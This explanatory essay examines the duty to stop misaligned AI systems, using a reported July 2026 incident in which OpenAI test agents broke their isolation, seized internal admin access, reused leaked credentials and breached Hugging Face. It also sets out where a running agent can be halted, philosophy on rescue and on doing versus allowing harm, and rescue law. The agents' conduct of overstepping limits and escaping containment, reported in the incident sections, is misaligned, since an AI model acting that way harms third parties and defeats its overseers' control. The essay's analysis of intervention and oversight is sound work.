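# The duty to intervene against a misaligned AI system, and what depends on being able to shut it down

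## What stopping an AI system involves and who can do it

The duty to intervene against a misaligned AI system is a moral or legal obligation to act against an AI system that is doing harm when one is able to. It may fall on a person, a company or a state. Writers on ethics and law have long disagreed about when the power to prevent harm brings a duty to use it. AI systems complicate the question because the power to stop them is uncertain. Several parties may each be able to halt part of a running system without any of them being able to halt all of it. One example is the July 2026 incident in which AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

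### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its own security team noticed the intrusion. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, recalled in November that the team first saw a mass of simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, that did not look like a human attacker's work, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. The team closed the way in, removed the intruder's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials (such as passwords and digital keys), IT Brief Australia reported. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end", but it did not know whose system it was.

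The agents came from an internal OpenAI test of how well the company's models could find and exploit security flaws, run with some safeguards switched off. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) reports in *The Law of Stop* that, according to later inquiries, some 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI's staff had not connected it to their test. On 17 July they contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert two days later led to an investigation, which on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it already had. The programmer Simon Willison (2026)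 points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible through this exchange. By then, a week had passed since the agents' last activity inside Hugging Face.

OpenAI was the party that could have acted earlier, and its own technical report of 26 August describes most of the missed chances. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, responders traced the activity to a security test, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the open internet again.

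OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was blunter, stating that the company had missed, and failed to act on, several warning signs. The record of earlier events rests largely on OpenAI's own word. According to Fortune (2026), the company asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the days from 7 to 13 July, which excludes both the June alarm and the partial shutdown of 5 July.

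### Misaligned systems, agents and the software around them

A misaligned AI system pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept, whether or not it is malicious. OpenAI had told the models to attack targets inside the test but had not intended them to leave it and attack another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the breach, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI said at first that the models were after the test's solutions, while METR and Redwood concluded, as Perez notes, that they were mainly trying to understand the automated scorer that graded them. The aim was narrow on either account, so a responder who waited for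 signs of hostile intent before intervening would not have seen any.

An agentic system is an AI model connected to software that lets it carry out multi-step tasks with tools, accounts and code, under little supervision. These systems range from ones that only propose actions for a person to approve to ones that run continuously and that a person can only override. The latter are the hardest to stop because no one checks the model's output before it takes effect.

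A model only produces output, and a separate program acts on it. When a model is asked to send an email, for example, it outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. Perez concludes that because this program is ordinary software, ordinary measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account, or cutting a connection will stop it whatever the model produces. The same applies to shutdown resistance, in which a system hinders its own shutdown. Researchers have produced this behaviour in experiments, but the model's output has no effect until a program executes it. The contrary property is corrigibility, which means that a system accepts correction and shutdown and does not work against them.

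The July record qualifies Perez's point. The agents had picked up credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet, so they could use permissions that OpenAI had not issued and could not cancel by itself.

### Intervention, from a single permission to full shutdown

An intervention is any act meant to limit or end a system's harmful operation. A stop is an intervention that interrupts all or part of a running system. A stop's trigger is the evidence or event that is enough, under a given rule, to require or permit it. The alarm of 27 June was a possible trigger, but the on-call staff judged it too weak. A stop is wrongful if someone makes it without sufficient cause or authority, or in a way that does avoidable harm.

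The mildest intervention is to limit a system by taking away a permission or narrowing what it can reach. OpenAI did this on 20 July when it at first denied its research workloads all outbound network access. Throttling a system means slowing it down, by allowing it fewer requests or less computing power, to give people time to investigate. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, mentions throttling alongside suspension and shutdown.

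Suspending a system means halting it with the expectation that it will start again, so restarting it is a separate decision. OpenAI's pause in early July went wrong at the restart, because the company had patched only the weaknesses it knew of and the agents found another.

Revoking access can mean cancelling an agent's credentials or blocking people from using a model. Blocking people can affect far more users than intended if the developer lacks the controls to single out the right ones. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, a rival developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

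Full shutdown ends the system's operation. OpenAI took nine days to reach it, even though it had trained the model itself and needed no one's permission. It stopped the active tests on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the research model's family and had locked its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. On 25 July, the company ended all training and inference (running a trained model to produce output) for the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more version that the earlier sweep had missed.

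Shutdown capability is a party's standing ability to halt a running system, including its copies and pending actions. This ability has to exist before an emergency, and detecting a problem is not enough. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In the complaint, he alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected an escaped agent within minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically. The run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has yet tested the allegation.

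### Six places to halt a running system

Control of an AI system is divided among its developer, who trains the model, its deployer, who puts it to use, and the infrastructure operator, who runs the machines. One firm may fill all three roles, but in ordinary commercial use the model and the program that uses it tend to run on different firms' servers. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt an agentic system, though he does not claim the list is exhaustive or prescribe an order.

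| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there achieves | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Developer | The model produces no new output | Instructions it has already issued |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The program loses that tool | The program, which may retry, use another tool or take another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | The program stops on that machine | The model, which still answers everyone else; the program may start again elsewhere |
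| The model's servers | Developer | The model answers no requests | The program, with tool calls already under way |
| Compute hardware | Chip maker or regulator | The operator cannot get the processors | Processors already in use |
| Power supply | Utility or data centre | The local equipment goes dark | Effects on outside systems |

Stopping an AI agent cleanly often requires the model's developer and the agent's deployer to act together. If an agent handles a firm's purchasing and the developer cuts off the model mid-task, an order the model requested a second earlier still goes out, because the deployer's program already has the instruction. If the deployer switches off the program's server, that order may never go out, but the model keeps serving every other customer, including anyone who starts the same program on another machine. Perez lists the model and its servers as separate places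 to halt a system, though the developer usually controls both and halting either leaves much the same activity unstopped.

Tool interfaces allow the finest control, since the deployer can remove one dangerous permission and keep the rest of the service. They are also the easiest to get around, as OpenAI found between 5 and 8 July. Hardware and electricity are at the other extreme. Export controls let governments decide who may acquire advanced processors, but not what the processors do once they are running. Cutting the power immediately stops the equipment it reaches, but it may destroy the logs that investigators need to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI's responders guarded against such a loss on 5 July by preserving the storage of the service they took offline.

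Perez acknowledges in a note that the July incident also exposed a site outside the six, the channel through which the agents exchanged messages. OpenAI's responders disabled 311 software repositories on 20 July to close this channel. Closing it leaves every agent running, but without the others' help.

Hugging Face's team stopped the intrusion on its own machines, where it could block the agents but could not shut them down. Agents in OpenAI's tests were still active on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and by then they were breaking into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

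### Copies, published weights and finished actions

A trained model is, in practice, a file of weights that anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published that file. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) explains that anyone can then download the weights and load them on other infrastructure. After that, the developer can halt only the copies on its own servers.

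When Hugging Face tried to process the attack material in July, closed models, which run under their developer's control, refused because of their safety restrictions, Wolf said in the ETN account. The team switched to an open model that it could adapt and run in its own environment, without an outside provider's limits. The developer of such a model would have no more control over a misaligned system built on it.

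A developer can miss copies of a model when shutting it down, even if the weights stay private. OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage, and only a small number of its staff used it, yet a version turned up after the company believed it had shut down the whole family. OpenAI (2026) said that by 28 July it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to researchers, but these measures work only on copies the developer knows about.

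Actions an agent has already finished are even harder to deal with, and Perez calls them the "blind spot" of stopping. Halting an agent at any of the six sites does not recall a message it has sent, reverse a payment it has made or restore a record it has changed. In one of his hypothetical cases, an agent diverts electricity to its own computation and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants stay down for days after someone halts the agent. The July agents had downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and copied part of a private dataset into a public one before anyone shut them out.

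What an agent leaves behind may also help later agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access to the service that OpenAI had tried to secure two weeks before. Shutting down all the earlier agents would not have removed those keys, which someone had to find and disable separately.

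### Who must act, who may, and who can

Hugging Face had the right and the ability to defend its own machines, but the source of the danger was in another company's systems. OpenAI could halt the agents at most of the sites that mattered without anyone's permission. The case that it owed a response is also the strongest, because it had created the danger. It had evidence for weeks, but its staff did not treat that evidence as sufficient. Perez notes that Hugging Face, a private firm, relied on its own defences to stop the agents, not on any law made for AI. He expects that with agentic systems, the actor best placed to recognise a danger will often have neither the authority nor the means to end it.

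It can be unclear who has a duty to stop an AI system when several parties each hold part of the evidence and any of them can assume that another is responsible. It can also be unclear who is allowed to stop it when doing so effectively means acting inside another company's systems or cutting off users who have done nothing wrong. Even who is able to stop it can be unclear when the program runs in one place, the model runs in another, and nobody is sure where all the copies are.

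## When being able to prevent harm creates a moral duty

The best-known argument that the power to prevent harm brings a duty to use it comes from Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which asked what people in rich countries owed to nine million refugees from East Bengal. Singer based his answer on the principle that anyone who can prevent something bad, without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, ought to do so. A sacrifice is comparable if the rescuer would cause something just as bad, do something wrong in itself or give up an equally important good. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should therefore wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with a child's life.

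Singer also offered a weaker version, which covers only very bad outcomes and imposes no duty if preventing them would sacrifice anything morally significant. The two versions can differ when a rescue requires a large sacrifice. Suppose a company can prevent one death only by withdrawing a product and laying off a hundred people. The strong version requires the withdrawal if a hundred lost jobs are less bad than a death, but the weak version may not, because losing a job is morally significant. Under both versions, the duty does not depend on how far away the victim is or how many other people could help.

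Other philosophers accept a duty to rescue but think it requires less sacrifice. T. M. Scanlon's Rescue Principle, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), applies when someone can prevent something very bad by making a slight or even moderate sacrifice, and it takes into account what the person has already given up in earlier rescues. Barry (2012), in *How Much for the Child?*, argues that we ordinarily have to make only moderate sacrifices even to save a child dying in front of us, and explains the exceptions by undue risk and the sharing of burdens. Jan Narveson rejects the duty altogether. According to the essay *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?*, he thinks that a person who walks past the pond has done something very bad but not something wrong.

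### Five conditions and three observers

Suppose an AI agent leaves a working password to a hospital's records system in a public code repository, with instructions for other agents on how to use it. Three people find the repository on the same morning: an engineer at the company that built the model and runs the agent, an employee of the cloud provider that rents machines to the company, and a university researcher with no ties to either firm. Whether each has a duty to intervene depends on five conditions.

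The harm has to be serious. Exposing patients' records and disrupting their treatment clearly qualifies for all three observers, because the harm to the patients is the same whoever sees it. If the password opened an empty test server, none of the three would have a duty to do much about it.

The person also has to know enough. *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* treats the duty as a guide to action, so it weighs possible results by how likely the person can reasonably believe them to be. The engineer can look up the agent's instructions and find out whether the hospital agreed to a security test. The cloud employee can see who rents the machines and how much traffic leaves them, but may have no idea what the customer's program is for. The researcher cannot even be sure that an AI agent wrote the messages. The engineer has a duty at least to check, because checking takes only a few minutes.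 A check can still mislead, as it did when OpenAI's responders correctly traced the alarm of 27 June to a security test, but the test itself was the danger.

Ability is a matter of degree. No one has a duty to do what they cannot do, though someone who made themselves unable to act may still be responsible for that. Otherwise, on the essay's account, ability depends on how likely the person's most effective option is to work. The more important the interest at stake, the lower that likelihood can be and still create a duty. The engineer can halt the agent and the cloud employee can suspend its machines, and either step will probably work unless copies are running elsewhere. The researcher can do neither, but can telephone the hospital and get the password changed. That may protect the patients better than halting the agent would, because other agents may already have read the instructions.

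The duty to intervene holds only if the expected losses are acceptable. The essay adds up the expected gains and losses of both the rescuer and the person rescued, so a clumsy swimmer has to count the concussion that a drowning child may suffer during the rescue. The engineer risks a spoiled test and an angry manager, and the cloud operator risks breaching its contract. The researcher would lose almost nothing by making a phone call, but testing whether the password works would be more serious, since that means breaking into the hospital's system.

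This way of counting leaves out third parties, on the grounds that the duty is owed to the person in need. That is a serious gap for AI systems. If the cloud operator suspends the machines, it may also cut off a pharmacy that rents space on them, and the pharmacy's customers are neither carrying out the rescue nor being rescued. Singer's principle handles this case better because it counts comparable harm to anyone.

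The last condition is that nobody else is better placed. In the essay, this condition affects how strong the duty is, not whether it exists. The best-placed person has a strong duty, while other obligations can fairly easily outweigh the duty of someone who is merely well placed, because a second-best rescuer may get in the way of a better rescue. The engineer can stop this one agent without affecting the pharmacy, so the cloud employee should normally call the engineer before suspending anything. But this reason applies only if the better-placed person would act, so it no longer applies if the engineer does not answer the phone.

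### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers hold that allowing harm is easier to justify than doing it. If they are right, a party that fails to stop a dangerous system might have a defence that an attacker would lack. James Rachels argued that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. Rachels judged the two men equally bad.

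The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several replies. Frances Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if doing so would bring the child back to life. If she is right, people who do harm can be made to bear burdens that people who allow it cannot. Warren Quinn thinks the distinction determines how good a justification someone needs, not how bad it is to act without one. On his view, the distinction does not help a cloud operator who, to avoid ten minutes' trouble, ignores a clear warning, because that is too weak a reason even for letting the harm happen.

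The distinction between doing and allowing harm helps a developer even less. Philippa Foot held that a person does harm by starting the sequence of events that leads to it, or by keeping that sequence going when it would otherwise stop. A person allows harm by removing a barrier that would have stopped the sequence, or by failing to step in. A developer that launches an agent starts the sequence and keeps it going by continuing to supply computing power. The university researcher only fails to step in. The cloud operator is harder to classify because it keeps the machines running as a service to someone else, and Fiona Woollard has objected that Foot gives no clear way to tell sustaining a sequence from merely enabling it.

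A simpler test is whether the harm would have happened if the party had never existed. It would have happened without the researcher, but not without the developer. The test fails, however, when someone else would have done the same thing. Frances Howard-Snyder describes an SS officer who tortures a man to death while a colleague stands ready to take his place. The victim would have died anyway, yet the officer plainly killed him, and the colleague's readiness does not lessen the wrong. Developers sometimes say that a rival would have built the same system if they had not. Even if that is true, it does not mean that they merely allowed the harm.

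Quinn's account applies to a developer who sees the warning and does nothing. He imagines a passenger on a train heading towards drowning people he wants to save. The passenger could stop the train before it hits someone tied to the track, but chooses not to because he wants to reach the people drowning. Quinn says that he kills the person on the track, since he lets the train continue to serve his own purpose. If he had held back for some other reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping the train, his failure to stop it would not have been a killing. By this reasoning, a developer that leaves a dangerous agent running to get its test results is doing harm, while one whose staff misread an alarm is not, at least by that omission. The comparison weakens as the system departs from what the developer wanted, because Quinn's train is taking the passenger where he wants to go.

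Philosophers disagree about how to classify a failure to stop harm that one set in motion earlier, as when someone poisons a drink in the morning and says nothing as the victim picks it up at noon. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) reports Hanna's argument that there is no stable position between treating this silence as doing harm and treating it as merely allowing harm. On this argument, reasons for thinking the silence worse than merely allowing harm tend to imply that it is equivalent to doing harm, while reasons against that equivalence tend to imply that it is merely allowing harm.

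On either result, the developer cannot excuse itself as a bystander. If failing to stop its own system counts as doing harm, the developer needs a very strong justification for leaving it on. If the failure counts only as allowing harm, the developer still launched the system, and must show that launching was reasonable on the evidence at the time. A developer that had tested carefully and met a danger nobody could have foreseen would be easier to defend on this second reading. OpenAI is in a weaker position, since it resumed its tests on 7 July after seeing agents seize control of an internal service.

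The distinction between doing and allowing harm can also count against intervening, when the intervention itself injures someone. Foot described the driver of a runaway trolley who can let it run into five people or steer it into one. She thought the driver was permitted to steer into the one, because he would be killing people either way and should kill fewer. Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, whose choice is between killing one person and letting five die. Thomson at first thought the bystander was permitted to turn the trolley, but in 2008 she decided that he was not.

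A developer halting its own system is like the trolley driver. It will be responsible for harm either way, so it should choose the lesser harm, even if that means cutting off the pharmacy. An outsider who cuts off the pharmacy to protect the hospital is like the bystander and needs a stronger justification. Most people think the bystander may turn the trolley, so the outsider may also be justified if the harm prevented is much larger than the harm done.

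### Duties from creation, profit, role and promise

Besides satisfying the five conditions, having created a danger therefore increases how much a party must give up to end it. If a criminal gang were attacking the hospital, the AI company might reasonably refuse to give up a month's revenue to help, but it cannot refuse on those grounds when the attacker is its own agent. Being better placed to help does not explain the difference, because the company might be equally able to help in both cases.

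A company may also have a duty to intervene because it benefits, either from a shared safety practice or from the risky system itself. The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of sailors who rescue any ship they find in danger. Even a sailor who has never needed rescuing is safer because of this practice and owes it a fair contribution. AI companies have a similar practice to support, since each is safer when the others report break-ins promptly. OpenAI benefited from this in July, when it learned of the breach from Hugging Face's announcement. A company that takes the income from a risky system also has little standing to ask others to pay for stopping it. The same applies to the cloud operator, which earns money for every hour the agent runs, though it earns the same from harmless customers and has less say over what its customers do.

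The Philosophers' Magazine describes duties that come from an accepted role as more specific and more demanding than a general duty to help others. An on-call engineer has to respond to an alarm, while a colleague who sees it can usually leave it to the person on duty. Roles also create competing obligations. The engineer owes the employer some obedience, so an instruction not to interfere with a test carries weight when the evidence is thin. It carries much less when the engineer is the best-placed person to prevent a serious harm, because the duty to rescue is strongest then.

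A company that makes a promise is bound by it only to do what it promised. According to Perez, in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the arrangement. OpenAI would break this promise if it shut the evaluators out, but not if it ignored their advice to halt a running system, because the proposal did not settle when a system has to be stopped. Promises can make a vague duty precise, but a company can also choose a promise that leaves out the most demanding part of the duty.

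### When many could act and none does

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The moving steps caught his clothes, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Over the next 22 minutes, more than a dozen people passed him. Two briefly tried to help, but none pressed the emergency stop button, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). The first emergency call came roughly 18 minutes after the fall, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, or later, according to Infobae. An employee of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, stopped the escalator at 5:21. By then McCluskey had no pulse. He was resuscitated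 but died ten days later.

Every rider who understood what was happening met all five conditions. A man was choking, the button was beside them, and they could have pressed it without sacrificing anything. Singer considered a similar case in 1972 and thought it absurd that someone at the pond would be less obliged to save the child because other people were standing around doing nothing. He wrote that being with others may make a person feel less guilty, but it does not change what the person ought to do. On this view, each rider who saw the danger had the full duty to press the button, even with eleven others present.

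Singer also answered a more careful argument for dividing the duty, which says that nobody has to give more than £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone in a similar position gave that much. He replied that the conclusion holds only if everyone else actually gives. Similarly, once one rider has pressed the button, the rest no longer need to, but they are not excused just because someone else ought to press it and hasn't.

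Some philosophers disagree and hold that the responsibility belongs to the group until a fair procedure divides it, after which each member owes only their share. This works reasonably well for burdens that people can split, such as the cost of monitoring AI systems across an industry. It does not work for a single action, such as pressing a shutdown button, that people cannot split. Stopping an AI agent can fall between these cases when the developer and the deployer each control part of the process. Each firm then has to do its own part and find out whether the other has done the rest.

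The riders at Davis station may not have been indifferent. Perez observes that some were willing to intervene but did not reach for the button, despite its markings. The two who pulled at McCluskey saw that he needed help but apparently did not think of pressing it, the one measure that would have worked. Perez also cites research by Richard Philpot and colleagues, who found in CCTV footage that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. A street conflict differs from an escalator accident, but the finding makes it hard to treat the bystanders' behaviour in the February death as normal.

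Two later accidents ended better. In June, an escalator caught a person's clothing, passers-by pressed the stop button, and rescuers freed the person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). On 31 July, an escalator at Davis station itself caught a woman's clothing, and she escaped with a hand injury after the rider ahead of her pressed the button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). The video of McCluskey's death had been in the news since May, so riders may have had the button in mind. Three accidents are too few to show why people act, but they fit the idea that knowing what to do matters at least as much as the number of people present.

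The MBTA had a stronger duty than any passer-by because it ran the escalator. Its general manager, Phil Eng, told NBC Boston that the inspector on duty had started at 4:45 and was working through the station's opening tasks. Robert Cotton, an escalator consultant, said that the authority had failed to meet the high standard of care that public carriers owe their passengers. Neither the authority's failure nor the riders' excuses the other.

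Naming one person who has to respond stops people from assuming someone else will, but it doesn't help if that person misunderstands what the alarm means. OpenAI already had on-call staff for the June alarm, and they let the run continue.

### Small chances of enormous harm

At the station, the danger was visible and certain. Warnings about AI systems are often weak, but the harm they point to may be very large. If the duty to intervene depends on expected value, it holds whenever *h* × *s* × *H* is at least as large as *C*, where *h* is the probability that harm will follow if nobody acts, *s* is the probability that stopping the system would then prevent it, *H* is the size of the harm, and *C* is the expected loss from stopping.

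Suppose a system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, and stopping it has a 50% chance of preventing them. Stopping it saves 50 lives on average. Now suppose the chance of disaster is only one in 100 million, but the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive. With the same chance of prevention, stopping the system saves 40 lives on average, so the case for stopping it is almost as strong. If *H* can be arbitrarily large, no chance is too small to create a duty. Anyone who described a terrible enough outcome could then oblige an operator to shut a system down. Philosophers call this result fanaticism, and many take it as a reason to reject the calculation.

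*When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* acknowledges that it seems strange to have a duty to do something with only a 0.0001 chance of success. But if an asteroid will kill everyone this weekend unless a rocket hits it, someone who could fire the rocket may have a duty to try, even if it will probably miss. The essay therefore argues for a sliding scale rather than a fixed minimum probability. In the asteroid case, however, the probability of harm without intervention, *h*, is 1, and only the probability of a successful rescue, *s*, is small. With a faint warning about an AI system, *h* is small too. Someone could therefore accept a duty to fire the rocket and still doubt that an unlikely harm creates a duty to intervene.

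A fixed minimum probability would stop the duty from growing without limit, and the essay allows readers to adopt one. But any such minimum is arbitrary, and it lets small risks add up. A company that ignores a thousand independent dangers, each with a one in a thousand chance of occurring, has about a 63 per cent chance of facing at least one.

A better reply is to count the remote chances of disaster on both sides. Shutting a system down might also have a small chance of causing a disaster, for instance if a hospital relied on it during an epidemic. When a warning is only a story, there may be an equally good story about the dangers of shutting the system down. A log showing an agent using a stolen password is different, because it is a specific reason to expect harm from leaving the agent running. On this view, the decision depends mainly on evidence, though the remote chances may not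 balance.

The response can also be proportionate to the strength of the evidence. A weak alarm may not justify shutting down a service, but it can easily justify reading the logs or withdrawing one permission. These measures take so little effort and cause so little disruption that even a small chance of preventing serious harm is enough to require them. An engineer who reads the logs will also often learn whether the danger is real.

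A duty to help can become too demanding when it applies repeatedly. Saving one life may take only a day, but saving 20,000 people at that rate would take almost 55 years. The essay therefore assesses the total sacrifice that a general policy of helping would require, and limits it. In its example, Peter is the only person who can rescue a hundred drowning children, and saving more than ten would severely harm him. He should rank the rescues by importance and carry out the top ten. An engineer who receives a thousand weak alarms a year could do the same, investigating the most serious ones first. This limits the duty without excluding any alarm merely because its probability is low.

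These replies belong to an older argument about how much morality can require. The political scientist Ryan Davis (2023) describes two standard answers to what affluent people owe distant strangers, one demanding and one moderate. Singer took the demanding side and accepted that, as the world then was, people ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering. He argued that this showed ordinary standards were too low, not that his principle was wrong. Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson had worried that people will stop following a moral code altogether if it is too demanding. Singer thought this unlikely, and pointed out that the worry concerns what we should demand of others, not what we ought to do ourselves.

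The objection is weaker when the duty falls on a company. Limits on the duty to rescue protect a person's friendships, projects and time, and a company has none of these. Its employees and customers do lose something in a shutdown, and those losses count. But a company can hire more people to read alarms, while Peter is alone in the water and can't bring in help.

### Duty, permission and reporting

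A person can have a good reason to help without having a duty to. 3:16 AM's *on doing and allowing harm*, an interview with Woollard, gives the example of running a marathon for a life-saving charity. There is a moral reason to run, but nobody is entitled to blame people who don't or demand an explanation from them. The researcher who found the hospital's password has a similar reason to spend the weekend looking for more. But if the researcher didn't tell the hospital about the one already found, the hospital could fairly demand an explanation.

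A person who has permission to act can choose whether to do so. The MBTA tells riders that anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency by pressing the red button, as Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reported. Every rider has this permission, but they have a duty to press the button only when someone is in danger. With AI systems, the problem is often a lack of permission. A researcher may have a strong reason to act against an agent but no permission to enter the machines it runs on, and outsiders who act alone can make matters worse.

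Reporting requires no such permission. It usually takes little effort, and it leaves the decision to someone with better information, so a person can have a duty to report without a duty to stop anything. For the researcher, calling the hospital and the AI company may be enough, since both can act on the warning. Filing a report is not enough for the engineer, who can halt the agent.

According to Elevator World's timeline, the passer-by who called for help at Davis station got a response, but the escalator kept moving for about another four minutes. The City of Cambridge advises people to press the stop button and call 911. American state laws on AI mostly deal with the equivalent of calling for help. According to Perez, they impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but give nobody the power to interrupt a running system.

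## When the law obliges a private party to act

English and American law impose no general duty to rescue a stranger. Someone who watches a child drown in Singer's shallow pond commits no crime and owes the parents no compensation, even if the rescue would only have meant wet shoes. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, knowing that another person needs help does not by itself oblige anyone to give it. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania applied this rule strictly in *Yania v. Bigan* (1959). A mine operator had urged a visitor to jump into a deep trench of water, then did not try to save him from drowning. The court held that the operator had no duty to rescue him, because the visitor was a competent adult who had chosen to jump.

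Under the same rule, none of the riders who passed Steven McCluskey at Davis station would be liable for his death, though the MBTA, as a public carrier, might be. The university researcher who finds the hospital's password usually has no duty under American law to tell anyone. A few states depart from the rule. Vermont requires people to give reasonable help to anyone they know to be in grave physical danger, but the maximum fine for failing to do so is $100.

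### Countries that punish a failure to help

Several European countries have made it a crime not to help. Section 323c of the German Criminal Code covers accidents, common dangers and emergencies. It applies when help is necessary and a person can reasonably be expected to give it, in particular without substantial danger to themselves and without breaching other important duties. The penalty is a fine or up to a year in prison. Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue* describes a case in which a court fined bystanders between €2,400 and €3,600. The Dutch equivalent protects only people in danger of death. Article 128 of the *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937* (droit-bilingue.ch) protects people in immediate danger of death and anyone the offender has injured.

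Article 223-6 of the French Penal Code creates two offences, each punishable by up to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine. One is failing to prevent a serious crime, or an offence against someone's physical integrity, that the person could have prevented by acting at once. The other is failing to assist a person in peril, either by acting or by calling for help. Both apply only if the person could have acted without risk to themselves or others. According to a ministerial reply published by the Assemblée nationale, a 2013 ruling requires people to both act and call for help if necessary.

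These statutes would require the researcher to raise the alarm once patients were in danger, though a phone call would normally be enough. They would cover few other AI incidents. The French duty of assistance protects people in peril, so an agent that steals data or empties bank accounts would not trigger it. The French offence of failing to prevent a crime would be even harder to apply, because an AI agent cannot commit a crime and prosecutors would probably need a human offender behind it. Both countries also punish only deliberate inaction. OpenAI's on-call staff believed the June alarm was a harmless test, so they would have lacked the necessary intent. And since German criminal law punishes only individuals, section 323c could apply to a cloud operator's employee but not to the company.

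German courts can punish a failure to act much more severely when the person was legally responsible for preventing the harm. Section 13 of the Criminal Code then treats the omission like an act, so a person who lets someone die may be guilty of homicide. Having created the danger is one recognised ground for that responsibility.

### A danger of one's own making

American civil law also has an exception for people who create a risk. Under the Restatement, someone whose conduct has created a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent the harm, even if they did nothing wrong at the time. A driver whose load falls onto the road through no fault of their own must still clear it or warn traffic. The injured person must show that the defendant's conduct created the risk, that the defendant knew or should have known about it, and that reasonable care would then have prevented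 the injury.

A developer that launches its own agent clearly has this duty, and so does a deployer that runs one. A cloud operator probably does not, because it rents the same machines to everyone and the customer decides what to run on them. A developer that publishes a model's weights has arguably created a risk as well, but afterwards it can do little more than take down the official download, release a corrected version and warn the users it knows of. The platform that hosts the weights played a smaller part in creating that risk, but if it learns that a particular model is dangerous and keeps distributing it, it is acting with each new download and can no longer claim that it merely failed to act. The researcher has no duty under this exception unless one of their own experiments started the agent.

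The exception mainly covers injuries to people and damage to property. American courts are much more reluctant to impose a duty of care when the only loss is financial. Much of what the July agents did to Hugging Face, such as copying private code and data, may therefore fall outside the exception.

Two sets of filings in Florida show why it matters whether a system contributed to the danger. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In November it also asked the court to dismiss amended suits by survivors and victims' families, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). Proving encouragement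 would leave the plaintiffs with less need to establish a duty to warn, because their complaint would be about what OpenAI's product did. If they can prove only that OpenAI failed to notice or report a dangerous user, they need an exception to the no-duty rule.

### Tarasoff and the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

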